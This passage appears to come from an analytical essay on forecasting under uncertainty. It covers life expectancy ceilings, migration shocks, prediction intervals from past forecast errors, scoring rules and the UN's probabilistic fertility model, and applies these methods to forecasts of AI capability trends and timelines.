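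The evidence on employment is equally mixed. HRD America reported in December 2026 that US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although employers had cut 6,000 jobs overall. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million US layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that data centre construction jobs were 319,000 above trend. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the layoff count leaves out people they never hired.

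These numbers fit Acemoglu's forecast, but they also fit the early years of a much larger change. Neither Davidson nor GATE predicts explosive growth while people still do most of the work. An explosion would show up in the data quickly, but it will take a long time to tell the modest forecasts apart. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about 1 percentage point from year to year, and one forecaster expects AI to add half a point more than another does. The difference would take about 16 years of data to reach twice its standard error. If the forecasters differed by 5 points, one year would be enough.

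Wages may be informative sooner than growth. If the economy needs some tasks that can't be automated, AI should make those tasks scarcer relative to everything else, and the people who do them should earn a growing share of income. If AI can eventually do everything, labour's share of income should shrink while output accelerates. A falling labour share without faster growth would fit neither account well, because it could come from firms replacing workers with machines that are only slightly cheaper.

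## Limits to life expectancy and sudden changes in migration

Demographers have mostly overestimated deaths, because people lived longer than expected. Their migration forecasts have been both too high and too low, because a new law, a war or an economic boom can change the numbers within a year.

### Ceilings on life expectancy

Life expectancy at birth is the average age people would reach if the death rate at every age stayed at its present level. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) tracked the highest national figure for women from 1840 onwards. This record rose from a little over 45 years, for Swedish women in 1840, to almost 85, for Japanese women when the article came out. A straight line rising by 0.243 years (nearly three months) per year explains 99.2% of the variation in the record. The men's record rose a little more slowly, by 0.222 years per year.

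The rise in life expectancy stayed steady although its causes changed. Before 1950 most of the gain came from fewer deaths among children and young adults, and afterwards it came mainly from people over 65 living longer. A Japanese woman aged 65 could expect to live 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more in 2000.

Meanwhile, experts kept announcing that the rise was nearly over. The table shows four of the limits they proposed. Oeppen and Vaupel discuss the first and last in the 2002 article, and the other two in a chapter of *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (Bengtsson, 2006).

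| Published | Declared limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1928, Louis Dublin | 64.75 years for either sex | New Zealand's non-Māori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921 |
| 1947, Whelpton and colleagues | 72.1 years in 2000 for white men born in the US | White American men passed it in the late 1980s |
| 1973, Tomas Frejka | Most likely 77.5 years | Japanese women were about seven years above it by 2002 |
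| 1990, Olshansky and colleagues | 35 more years at age 50 | Japanese women passed it in 1996 |

Oeppen and Vaupel found that the limits on life expectancy published from 1928 to 1990 were broken an average of five years after publication. That average makes the experts look slightly worse than they were, because it leaves out some newer limits that no population had yet exceeded, and because a limit counts as broken once the life expectancy of women in any one country exceeds it. Dublin based his limit of 64.75 years on American data, and the United States as a whole did not reach it until the early 1940s.

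Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach "in the light of present knowledge", assuming no radical innovations. This gave a fair estimate of what the medicine of 1928 could achieve, but a poor forecast, because medicine kept improving.

Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel (1990) made a similar argument. They calculated that death rates in the United States would have to fall by 55% at all ages for life expectancy to reach 85. Curing all the major degenerative diseases would cut death rates by 75%, so they thought it highly unlikely that life expectancy would ever exceed 85. But a fall of 55% is less extreme than it sounds, because death rates that drop 2% a year are down 55% after 40 years.

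Whether that limit has been broken depends on whether it applies to women alone or to both sexes together. Life expectancy for Japanese women passed 85 in 2002, but for Japanese men and women together it was still about 84 in 2019. Olshansky said in 2024 that the outcome was "exactly as we had predicted", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Lifespan Might Be About to Hit a Ceiling, Experts Say*.

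### The Lee-Carter method

Demographers who reject ceilings usually extrapolate death rates instead. The best-known way to do so is the method that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992:

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a(x) is the average pattern of death rates by age. The index k(t) is the general level of mortality in year t, and b(x) is how strongly the death rate at age x responds to it. Forecasters estimate a, b and k from past data, then project only k, usually by assuming that it keeps falling by its average yearly amount, with random variation around that path.

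Suppose k falls by 1 a year, and b is 0.04 at age 5 and 0.02 at age 70. The death rate then falls by about 4% a year at age 5 and 2% a year at age 70. Over 20 years, a death rate at age 70 of 20 per 1,000 people drops to about 13 per 1,000.

Girosi and King (2007) showed that the method is a special case of a simpler model, a random walk with drift, and proved that, because b never changes, its forecast age pattern always becomes unrealistic eventually. For example, if the death rate at 65 is 1.6 times the rate at 60, but falls 2% a year while the rate at 60 falls 1%, the two will be equal after 47 years. After that, the forecast has 60-year-olds dying at a higher rate than 65-year-olds.

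Lee-Carter forecasts of life expectancy have still tended to be too low. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, tested several methods on women born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are now largely known. For the country with the highest life expectancy, Lee-Carter forecasts were 2.37 years too low on average. A newer method that constrains how death rates can change was off by 0.36 years.

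More elaborate versions have not clearly improved forecasts of life expectancy. Booth and colleagues (2006) compared the original with four variants, using data from ten countries for 1986 to 2000. The variants forecast the logarithms of death rates up to 61% more accurately, but the accuracy of their life expectancy forecasts did not differ significantly. One likely reason is that, on a logarithmic scale, a proportional error in the death rate counts as much at age 10 as at age 80, although an error at 10 barely affects life expectancy because so few people die at that age.

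The choice of past data can matter more than the choice of variant. Norway's forecasters use a version of Lee-Carter, and their life expectancy forecasts have been consistently too low. Thomas and colleagues report that the errors have shrunk, partly because the forecasts now extend a more recent trend. The forecasters moved the start of their data from 1950 to 1968 for the 2014 projection, and to 1990 for the next two. The shorter history helps as long as recent gains last, but it will make the forecasts too high if those gains slow down.

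### Where the gains stopped or slowed

Some forecasts of life expectancy were much too optimistic. The National Research Council found that life expectancy in the former Soviet Union had stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years since 1970, although every projection had assumed a rise. In sub-Saharan Africa, 20-year forecasts of life expectancy were almost five years too high. Weak economic growth and slow development of health services may have contributed to this error, in addition to AIDS.

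Setbacks like these barely affect Oeppen and Vaupel's line, because it follows whichever country has the highest life expectancy. If the leader stalls, another country can take over the record. That makes the line a poor guide for any single country. In the volume Bengtsson edited, Ronald Lee and Juha Alho argued that leading countries tend to drop below the line after a while.

The rise in record life expectancy has also slowed. According to Japan's official life tables, women's life expectancy rose from 84.6 years in 2000 to about 87.5 in 2019. At the old pace it would have reached 89.2. Japanese forecasts from around 2000 illustrate both kinds of error. In 1997 official forecasters expected life expectancy for men and women together to be 82.95 years in 2050, but Japan passed that level by about 2012. Another forecast, which extended the fall in death rates since 1950, gave 90.9 years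 for 2050. To reach that from about 84 in 2024, Japan would have to gain more than a quarter of a year annually, faster than it has for some time.

Gains in life expectancy have slowed in Western Europe too. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions there. In the 1990s men gained about 100 days of life expectancy a year and women about 72. By 2018–2019 the gains had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women. The slowdown was closely linked to death rates between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Germany and France.

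Bonnet and colleagues are fairly optimistic, because gains in life expectancy held up much better in the leading regions than elsewhere. But women in the top tenth of regions gained only 44 days a year in the 2010s, down from 60 in the 1990s and well below the 89 days a year of Oeppen and Vaupel's line. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (2025) found that gains slowed after 2011 in every country studied except Norway.

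Olshansky's 2024 study covers the longest-lived populations, whose life expectancy rose by an average of six and a half years after 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. The data end in 2019, so the gain was about 2.2 years a decade, not far below the old record pace. The average alone is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, and the case for one depends on gains having shrunk during the period.

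The two camps differ far more about the future. Vaupel thought that half the girls born around 2000 in countries such as France and Japan might live to 100. Olshansky's team expected 12.8% of girls born in Hong Kong in 2019 to reach that age, and only 3.1% of American girls, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Nobody can check these forecasts until the next century.

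Andrade and colleagues instead followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, women's average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. With six forecasting methods, the estimated gain for the 1939–2000 generations is between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37% to 52% slower. Some of these methods produced forecasts that were too low in the earlier test, so the true slowdown may be smaller.

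Much of the slowdown in life expectancy gains has already happened. In Switzerland, falling death rates under age 5 used to add 0.24 years of life per birth year and now add only 0.07, because few young children now die. Even if later death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the total Swiss gain would be 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 before. This supports Olshansky's old point that a population can make the large gains from preventing infant deaths only once, but it doesn't support any particular ceiling, since lifespans keep rising in all these forecasts.

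### Why migration breaks trends

In *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, Lutz and Goldstein (2004) note that forecasters mostly extrapolate mortality with formal models but rely more on judgement for migration. Forecasters predicted the direction of net migration correctly in only about 60% of the cases the National Research Council examined, little better than chance.

In most countries net migration is too small for this to matter much. The exceptions were large, sudden movements, such as workers moving to oil-rich states, people fleeing wars and disasters, and refugees later returning. In a few countries, most of them small, net migration exceeded 5% of the population a year in some periods. The United Arab Emirates and Liberia are examples. A country that gains 5% a year from immigration grows by 28% in five years, so a forecast that assumed no migration would be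 22% too low.

Norway is a good test because its forecasters have published their errors. It is outside the European Union but lets EU citizens live and work there. Until 2005 its forecasters consulted experts and assumed that net migration would stay constant at close to its recent level. This worked reasonably well until 2004, when the EU admitted ten new members, most of them much poorer than Norway, and an unforeseen inflow of workers began.

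The 2005 projection is the most instructive of those that missed this inflow, because the enlargement had already happened. The forecasters knew about the decision but not how many people would respond to it. Their error also affected other parts of the forecast. Many immigrants were women of childbearing age, so there were more births than expected. Most immigrants were of working age, so the number of old people per worker rose later than projected.

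Statistics Norway then began to model immigration from differences in income and employment between Norway and other countries. The 2008 projection assumed much higher migration and has been the most accurate overall at five to ten years ahead. In 2009 and 2010 the forecasters expected a weaker economy to reduce immigration, but immigration stayed high. In 2016, after many asylum seekers had arrived, they added an allowance for refugees. The expected migrants either never came or, in many cases, were refused residence, so the projection was far too high. The forecasters made large errors both when they missed a sudden change in migration and when they expected one that did not happen.

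Even a nearly correct population total can hide uncertainty about migration. Norway's 2020 projection overestimated the population at the start of 2021 by 792 people. It underestimated immigration and emigration by about 10,000 each, and these errors almost cancelled out.

### Declared limits on AI

People have also announced limits on what AI can do. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, then lost to the computer Deep Thought in 1989. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A grades on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of them, and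 in March GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

Hut and Caplan, like Dublin, judged the future by what existing methods could do. The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, shows how quickly such a judgement can now go out of date. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The odds of success had risen about 27-fold in 13 months. Anyone who concluded from the first score that AI could not do freelance work would soon have been wrong, although the best agent still fails on most projects.

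Predictions that AI would soon succeed have also failed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after 2021.

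These examples are famous partly because they turned out to be wrong, so they cannot show how often either kind of claim fails. Measuring that would require collecting many dated claims before their outcomes were known. Even then, a claim that AI will never do something can be proved wrong but never right, whereas Levy could win his bet because it had a deadline. A list of settled "never" claims will therefore contain only failures, just as Oeppen and Vaupel could calculate a time to failure only for the ceilings that life expectancy had already passed.

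### Decisions that break AI trends

AI companies and governments can interrupt progress much as governments interrupt migration. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, then released a model of the same class for general use in June. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's alignment standards. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. These decisions delayed public access by a month or two, which is short even compared with METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

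Agreed limits on AI could cause a larger break. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that companies could easily game this measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. As with Norway in 2005, forecasters who knew the rule would still have to predict how people would respond to it.

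A trend model cannot contain such a decision, because its only input is the date:

log(time horizon) = a + b × date + error

The model uses only data up to December 2026, so it gives the same forecast whether or not companies agree on a limit in 2027. Its margin of error doesn't account for such a limit either, because it comes from years in which none existed.

A forecaster can add the decision as a separate scenario. If a time horizon of 40 hours keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 400 hours in a year. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agreement holds it at 40. The average of the two outcomes is about 330 hours, which matches neither, so it is better to report both with their probabilities. But the 20% has to come from judgement, which can be badly wrong, as Norway's refugee allowance of 2016 shows. A forecaster without good grounds for a probability can instead forecast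 about 400 hours on the condition that nobody imposes a limit.

Decisions also differ in what they delay. A halt to training would delay the capability itself, while a company that only withholds a model mainly delays the model's effects outside the company.

Forecasts can also prompt decisions that make them wrong. Thomas and colleagues point out that governments may change policy because of a population projection, and that forecasters are less to blame for the resulting error. If a forecast of dangerous AI by 2028 persuaded companies to stop training in 2027, the forecast would look like a failure in the record, even if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived by 2028.

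## Prediction intervals built from past errors

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. The most direct way to build one is to measure how wrong earlier forecasts were and assume the new one could be just as wrong. Forecasters can then allow for wars, new laws and changes in family life without predicting any of them, provided such surprises are about as common as before. In 1981 Keyfitz argued that demographers could not be blamed for inaccurate population forecasts 20 years ahead, but could be held responsible for warning people how large the errors were likely to be.

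### Errors in the growth rate

An error of 5% is poor for a 5-year forecast and good for a 40-year one. To compare forecasts of different lengths, Keyfitz and the statistician Michael Stoto both measured the error in the average annual growth rate. If a population goes from P(0) to P(t) in t years, that rate is:

r = ln[P(t) ÷ P(0)] ÷ t

Suppose a demographer projects that a country of 100 million people will grow to 130 million in 25 years, and it grows to 120 million. The forecast growth rate was 1.05% a year and the actual rate was 0.73%, so the error was 0.32 percentage points. *The Accuracy of Population Projections* (Stoto 1983) calculates the forecast rate from the forecaster's own estimate of the starting population and the actual rate from the true one. The measure therefore excludes errors in the starting population and reflects only the assumptions about growth.

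Keyfitz compared more than 1,000 forecasts for about 60 countries, made between roughly 1955 and 1975, with what happened. Two-thirds of the errors were no more than about 0.4 percentage points. For developed countries, the typical error was about 0.2 points.

Stoto calculated the standard deviation of forecast errors for two sets of forecasts. It was 0.52 points for the US Census Bureau's forecasts from 1945 to 1970, which came from only six starting years, and 0.28 points for UN forecasts for developed regions, which included many more cases. Stoto chose 0.3 for the United States and called the choice optimistic.

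A standard deviation in the growth rate leads directly to a prediction interval. If the forecast is P and the growth rate is too low by e every year, the actual population after t years will be P × exp(e × t). If e is normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, the interval is:

P × exp(±z × s × t)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and about 1 for a two-thirds interval. For a 95% interval with s = 0.003 (0.3 percentage points) and t = 25 years, z × s × t is 0.147. The limits are then exp(−0.147) and exp(0.147) times the forecast, or 14% below and 16% above it. With Stoto's more pessimistic figure of about 0.5 points, the range would be 22% below to 28% above.

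Stoto's two-thirds interval for the United States population in 2000 was 241 million to 280 million people, and the 95% interval was 224 million to 302 million. The census counted 281 million, just above the narrower interval and well inside the wider one. The growth rate was about 0.3 percentage points higher than forecast, almost exactly one of Stoto's standard deviations. One outcome cannot prove that the intervals had the right width, but they were at least a sensible guide.

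### An interval that was too narrow

In *Measuring in Advance the Accuracy of Population Forecasts*, Keyfitz (1989) simulated Canada's population from 1980 to 2020 a thousand times, picking fertility, improvement in mortality and net immigration at random from the record of the previous 60 years. The simulated totals for 2020 averaged 32.2 million, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 million. Past forecast errors gave almost the same spread. Keyfitz was surprised that picking years at random did no worse than careful official forecasts.

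Canada had about 38 million people in 2020, three standard deviations above the average. Keyfitz had made claims only for the spread, not the average. But the UN's 1980 projection of 34.2 million for 2020 was also too low, by about two standard deviations, and by 1986 the UN had cut it to 31.6 million.

The two methods agreed, but both gave too narrow a range. In the calculation from past errors, Keyfitz lowered the typical error from 0.2 to 0.14 points because forecasts seemed to be improving. With 0.14, the 95% interval around 32.2 million runs from 29 million to 36 million. With 0.2, its upper end would still have fallen just short of the actual figure, and with Stoto's 0.3 it would have run from about 25 million to 41 million. Forecasters who expect to do better than their predecessors need strong evidence before narrowing the range.

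### Why it matters that errors persist

The formula assumes that a forecaster who is wrong about growth stays wrong in the same direction. If each year's error were independent of the last, overestimates in some years would partly offset underestimates in others. The spread would then grow with the square root of time, and the interval would be P × exp(±z × s × √t). The table shows 95% intervals under both assumptions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points in any single year.

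| Years ahead | Independent yearly errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.6% | ±0.6% |
| 25 | ±3% | −14% to +16% |
| 50 | ±4% | −25% to +34% |

At 25 years, the spread with persistent errors is five times as large, because 25 is five times its own square root.

Stoto's data strongly favour persistent errors over independent ones. If errors were independent, the error in the average growth rate should be half as large over 20 years as over 5, but Stoto found no significant effect of forecast length. The Census Bureau forecast starting from 1945 underestimated annual growth by 0.86 percentage points over the first 5 years and by 0.90 over 30 years. Among the US forecasts, the starting year explained more than 95% of the variation in error. Forecasts from 1945 and 1950 were all too low, and the later ones were all too high. This pattern is consistent with assumption drag, in which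 forecasters' mistaken beliefs in the starting year affect the forecast for every later date.

Forecast errors persist only partly from one period to the next, however. *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), uses a simple model of fertility errors in industrial countries, with a correlation of 0.63 between successive five-year periods. If the correlation shrinks by that factor with each further period, the error accumulated over 25 years is about 3.7 times a single period's error, compared with 2.2 times if errors were independent and 5 times if they persisted fully.

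The National Research Council panel then built intervals for the UN's 1998 projections from errors in four earlier UN forecasts. Its model of growth-rate errors included lasting deviations, yearly fluctuations and errors shared between countries. For China ten years ahead, the 95% interval ran from 3.6% below the projection to 3.8% above it. For 13 large countries 50 years ahead, the typical interval's width was 73% of the projection. The world interval's width was only 22% of the projection, because country errors partly cancel. After the panel also allowed for errors in the starting population and errors shared between regions, the world interval for 2050 ran from 7.9 billion to 10.9 billion people, around a UN projection of 8.9 billion.

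### Correcting Finnish fertility forecasts

Forecasters can use past errors to shift the centre of a forecast as well as to set the width of its interval. Duerst, Schöley and colleagues applied this approach to Finland, where the total fertility rate fell to 1.26 in 2023, in *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors*, a 2024 working paper from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research.

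Their main model assumes that women will gradually stop postponing births by 2050, so that fertility recovers somewhat. To find out how wrong such a model tends to be, they used it to make forecasts from earlier dates in Finland, Sweden and Norway. Each forecast used 30 years of data and ran up to 47 years ahead, and they compared the results with actual fertility. The model mostly forecast too many births, and its errors were already large in the first few years.

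Duerst and colleagues fitted a lopsided bell curve to these errors, whose spread could widen but not shrink as forecasts got longer. They then adjusted 5,000 simulated paths of Finnish fertility to match the curve. Before the adjustment, the middle forecast for 2070 was 1.56 children per woman, with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 2.03. Afterwards it was 1.44, with an interval of about 1.1 to 1.7. The adjusted forecast gives a 14% chance that fertility in 2070 will be below its 2023 level.

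Over the test years, the adjusted 95% intervals contained actual fertility 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the unadjusted ones. For the 80% intervals, the adjustment raised coverage from 47% to 75%. Coverage improved even though the adjusted intervals were narrower on average, because the unadjusted ones were much too narrow in the early years and unnecessarily wide later.

The test was easier than it sounds because, for Finland and Sweden, the years used for testing (1976 to 2022) were almost the same as those used to measure the errors (1974 to 2021). Denmark was the only country not used in the adjustment. The 91% is therefore better evidence of how well the curve fits the Nordic past than of how well it will work in future.

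Assuming that past bias will continue is also risky. The US forecasts had been too low on average, but Stoto assumed that the next error was as likely to be high as low. That was wise, because American forecasters who had missed the baby boom went on to overestimate births. The case for assuming continued bias is stronger in Finland because the adjustment applies to one fixed model that will keep predicting a recovery, whereas forecasters who revise their assumptions after each mistake may reverse their bias.

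### How scoring rules work

Checking how often outcomes fall inside the intervals is not enough, because a forecaster can pass that test with ranges too wide to be useful. A scoring rule penalises width as well. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the interval score is:

(u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance by which y falls outside the range)

Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds ten points. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% interval of 95 million to 105 million people and another gives 90 million to 110 million. If the outcome is 104 million, they score 10 and 20, so the forecaster with the narrower interval does better. If it is 107 million, the first scores 10 + 10 × 2 = 30 and the second still scores 20.

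The continuous ranked probability score grades the whole forecast distribution rather than one range. Its formula is:

average distance between forecast and outcome − ½ × average distance between two random draws from the forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 100 million and 110 million, and the outcome is 104 million. The two values miss the outcome by 4 million and 6 million, an average of 5 million. Two random draws from the forecast are the same half the time and 10 million apart otherwise, so they differ by an average of 5 million. The score is the average miss minus half the average difference between draws, or 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 million. For a forecast of a single number, the score is the size of the error.

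Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Scores are useful mainly for comparing forecasts. In AI research, Nguyen and Fithian used several scoring rules to show that their revised estimates of time horizons better predicted models' results on tasks.

### How real forecasts scored

Almost nobody had scored real population forecasts this way before *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (Keilman, 2020), which covers France, the Netherlands and Norway. Most of the forecasts came from Uncertain Population of Europe, a project that simulated the populations of 18 countries 3,000 times each from 2003 onwards. Its researchers set the spread of the simulations to match how much fertility, mortality and migration had varied in the past.

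The table gives interval scores for that project's 80% intervals in 2018, 15 years ahead. Keilman divided each score by the forecast population to make countries of different sizes comparable.

| Country | Interval score | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.053 | Inside the interval |
| France, with the starting population corrected | 0.069 | Inside the interval |
| Norway | 0.513 | Above the interval |

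Norway's score is almost ten times the Dutch one, although its interval was only slightly wider. The Norwegian interval spanned about 6.5% of the forecast population, and the actual population was about 4.5% above the top of it. The score multiplies that miss by ten, which accounts for nearly the whole total. The miss came from the same wave of workers from the EU's new members that caused errors in Norway's official projections. The wave began within a year or so of the forecast, and variation in earlier migration did not indicate how large it would be.

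The French forecast did badly because its starting population was too low. It began from 59.6 million people in 2003, a figure statisticians later revised to 60.1 million. The intervals for the first few years were so narrow that this 0.8% error put the actual population far outside them. Under another scoring rule, which heavily penalizes overconfidence, the French forecast for 2005 scored 49.6, but it would have scored 5.2 with the corrected starting figure. Keilman recommends treating the starting population as uncertain wherever officials may revise it, a source of uncertainty that Stoto's measure excludes by design.

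Different scoring rules can rank the same forecasts differently. Another group's forecast for Norway, starting in 1996, had wider intervals than the 2003 forecast. Keilman preferred the 2003 forecast for its narrower intervals, using a modified score that penalises misses only lightly. On the standard interval score, where lower is better, the older forecast did much better 15 years ahead (0.231 against 0.513). The comparison is imperfect because the older forecast was tested on 2011 and the newer one on 2018. But anyone who would be harmed by an outcome outside the interval should prefer the standard score.

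In *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, Alho and Keilman (2026) examined a Norwegian forecast for 2003 to 2023. They worked out births, deaths and net migration from changes in particular age groups, and scored the forecast for each with the deviance, a measure of how badly a forecast distribution fits the outcome. The forecasts for net migration consistently fit worst. Over 20 years, the forecast distributions for births were more accurate than those for deaths at ages 80 and over, but less accurate than those for deaths below 75. Beyond 20 years, accuracy seems to fall much faster for births than for deaths. A single error rate for the whole population hides these differences, so intervals for school places and nursing homes should have different widths.

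### An interval for an AI timeline

A forecaster can apply the same method to an AI timeline that depends on a growth rate. For example, if a capability requires task time horizons to double 8 times from today's level, and each doubling takes 6 months, the capability arrives in 4 years. If past forecasts of the doubling time were typically off by a factor of 1.5, the range is 4 ÷ 1.5 to 4 × 1.5, or 2.7 to 6 years.

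The calculation expresses error in the growth rate as a ratio rather than in percentage points, because time horizons grow several hundred per cent a year and Keyfitz and Stoto both found larger errors where populations grew fast (Keilman 1998). Like Stoto's calculation, it assumes that any error in the rate persists until the threshold is reached.

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, task length doubles 8 times in 29 months. If the best model reached about 40 hours in November 2026, as the last columns of the table assume, the best model in spring 2029 would reach about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. One can estimate how wrong such a forecast might be by comparing earlier expectations with what followed.

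| Expectation | Expected doubling time | Doubling time since | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.8 months | 1.9 |
| Rate that Greenblatt reported for early 2025, extended from August | 4.4 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 |
| Cotra's median forecast, January 2026 | 5.1 months | 3.4 months | 1.5 |

The typical ratio is about 1.5, the same as in the invented example. Applying it to 29 months gives a range of 19 to 43 months, or mid-2028 to mid-2030.

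That range is roughly a two-thirds interval, so forecasters should expect the outcome to fall outside it about a third of the time. If doubling times returned to the long-run trend of seven months, the threshold would be 56 months away, in mid-2031. An interval that excludes that possibility is too narrow for most planning. A 95% interval from a large set of errors this size would run from about 13 months to more than 5 years.

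All three expectations were too slow, but shifting the whole range earlier, as Duerst and colleagues shifted Finnish fertility down, could overcorrect. The new forecast already uses the faster recent rate, which may not last. In the United States, the Census Bureau had similarly adopted the higher birth rates of the baby boom by the time they began to fall.

The range for the growth rate moves the date 10 months earlier or 14 months later. The possible error in the starting level that ErnestScribbler found moves it by only about four months.

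### Three errors are too few

Stoto could use 14 forecasts for each of 24 regions, while the AI table has three rows. Statisticians widen an interval when they have estimated its spread from only a few cases. With three independent errors, the 95% interval for the 10,000-hour threshold would run from 8 months to nearly 9 years, a range that a forecaster could guess without any calculation.

The three errors are also not independent, because they cover overlapping periods and all end with the same measurement. If the best model's time horizon in November 2026 was really 20 hours rather than 40, Cotra's forecast would have had almost exactly the right rate, and the rate from August 2025 would have been slightly too fast. Keilman similarly points out that checking population intervals for Africa's 56 countries and territories gives far fewer than 56 independent tests, because neighbours share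 causes of error.

The typical error also depends on which forecasts are included. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a 2026 blog page, extrapolated the recent pace and projected week-long tasks by late 2026, which is about what happened, so including it would make the typical error smaller. Anyone who picks forecasts after the outcome is known can make the record look better or worse, but the UN's series of revisions allows few such choices.

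METR has also changed what it measures. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones. METR also cut its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12 within weeks. By Costa's comparison of the old and new task sets, the change of tasks alone would make a correct forecast of the doubling time look about 20% too slow. Part of the ratio of 1.9 for March 2025 therefore comes from the change in measurement rather than a mistake about AI. According to ErnestScribbler, the doubling time itself could also be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, and METR's published data are not enough to tell whether they did.

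Forecasters can collect more past errors by doing what Duerst and colleagues did for Finland. They could apply a fixed rule, such as "the next two years will match the last two", at many past dates and record how wrong it would have been. The National Research Council suggests such artificial forecasts where real ones are scarce, though it warns that their errors are usually larger than those of real forecasts, sometimes much larger. For AI, these errors would all come from the same seven years of data, in which growth only got faster, so they could show how forecasters miss an acceleration but not a slowdown.

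AI forecasters could also borrow errors from other forecasts, such as those of chip production or of scores on other benchmarks. Stoto did something similar, using the UN's record for other developed regions to judge US forecasts. Stoto showed that the UN's errors for developed regions had stayed about the same size across four starting years, but nobody has shown that errors in forecasts of chip production resemble errors in forecasts of what AI can do.

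Finally, the oldest of the three AI expectations is only 20 months old, while the 10,000-hour threshold is 29 months away, so the interval already covers a longer period than any forecast in the record it is built from. An interval for a timeline with a median of 2047 would have to extrapolate from errors over less than two years to errors over more than twenty.

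## The United Nations statistical model and its intervals

In July 2014 the United Nations issued its first official population projections with probabilities attached, according to Alkema, Gerland and colleagues in *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections*. Until then it had shown uncertainty mainly by publishing high and low variants, which add or subtract half a child per woman in every country and carry no probability. The new prediction intervals come from a statistical model of how birth and death rates have changed since 1950, to which the UN added migration in 2024. Keyfitz and Stoto based their intervals on the errors of old forecasts instead.

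### Three phases of fertility

In *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries*, Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2011) divide the history of fertility into three phases. In Phase I, fertility is high and has not begun to fall. Every country has left this phase, so the model omits it. Phase II is the long decline, and Phase III is the period of low fertility that follows. A country enters Phase III once its total fertility rate (TFR), averaged over five-year periods, has risen twice in a row while below 2. Twenty countries had done so by 2010, and 39 by the 2024 revision.

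In Phase II, the model subtracts an expected decline from the current TFR, f, and adds a random error:

next TFR = f − g(f) + error

Fertility tends to fall slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears replacement level. One S-shaped (logistic) curve minus another has this pattern, so demographers call g a double-logistic function:

g(f) = d ÷ [1 + exp(−4.4 × (f − Δ₄ − Δ₃/2) ÷ Δ₃)] − d ÷ [1 + exp(−4.4 × (f − U + Δ₁/2) ÷ Δ₁)]

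Each country has its own values for these parameters. The table explains them, with invented values for one country.

| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Largest possible decline in five years | 1 child |
| U | TFR at which the decline begins (the sum of the four Δs) | 7 |
| Δ₁ | Range over which the decline speeds up | 1 (from 7 to 6) |
| Δ₂ | Range over which it stays near full speed | 2.5 (from 6 to 3.5) |
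| Δ₃ | Range over which it slows down | 2 (from 3.5 to 1.5) |
| Δ₄ | TFR at which it has slowed to a tenth of d | 1.5 |

In this country, the expected decline over five years is 0.1 children when the TFR is 7, 0.99 when it is 5, 0.5 when it is 2.5 and 0.1 when it is 1.5. In the 2011 version, the expected decline is zero when the TFR is below 1.

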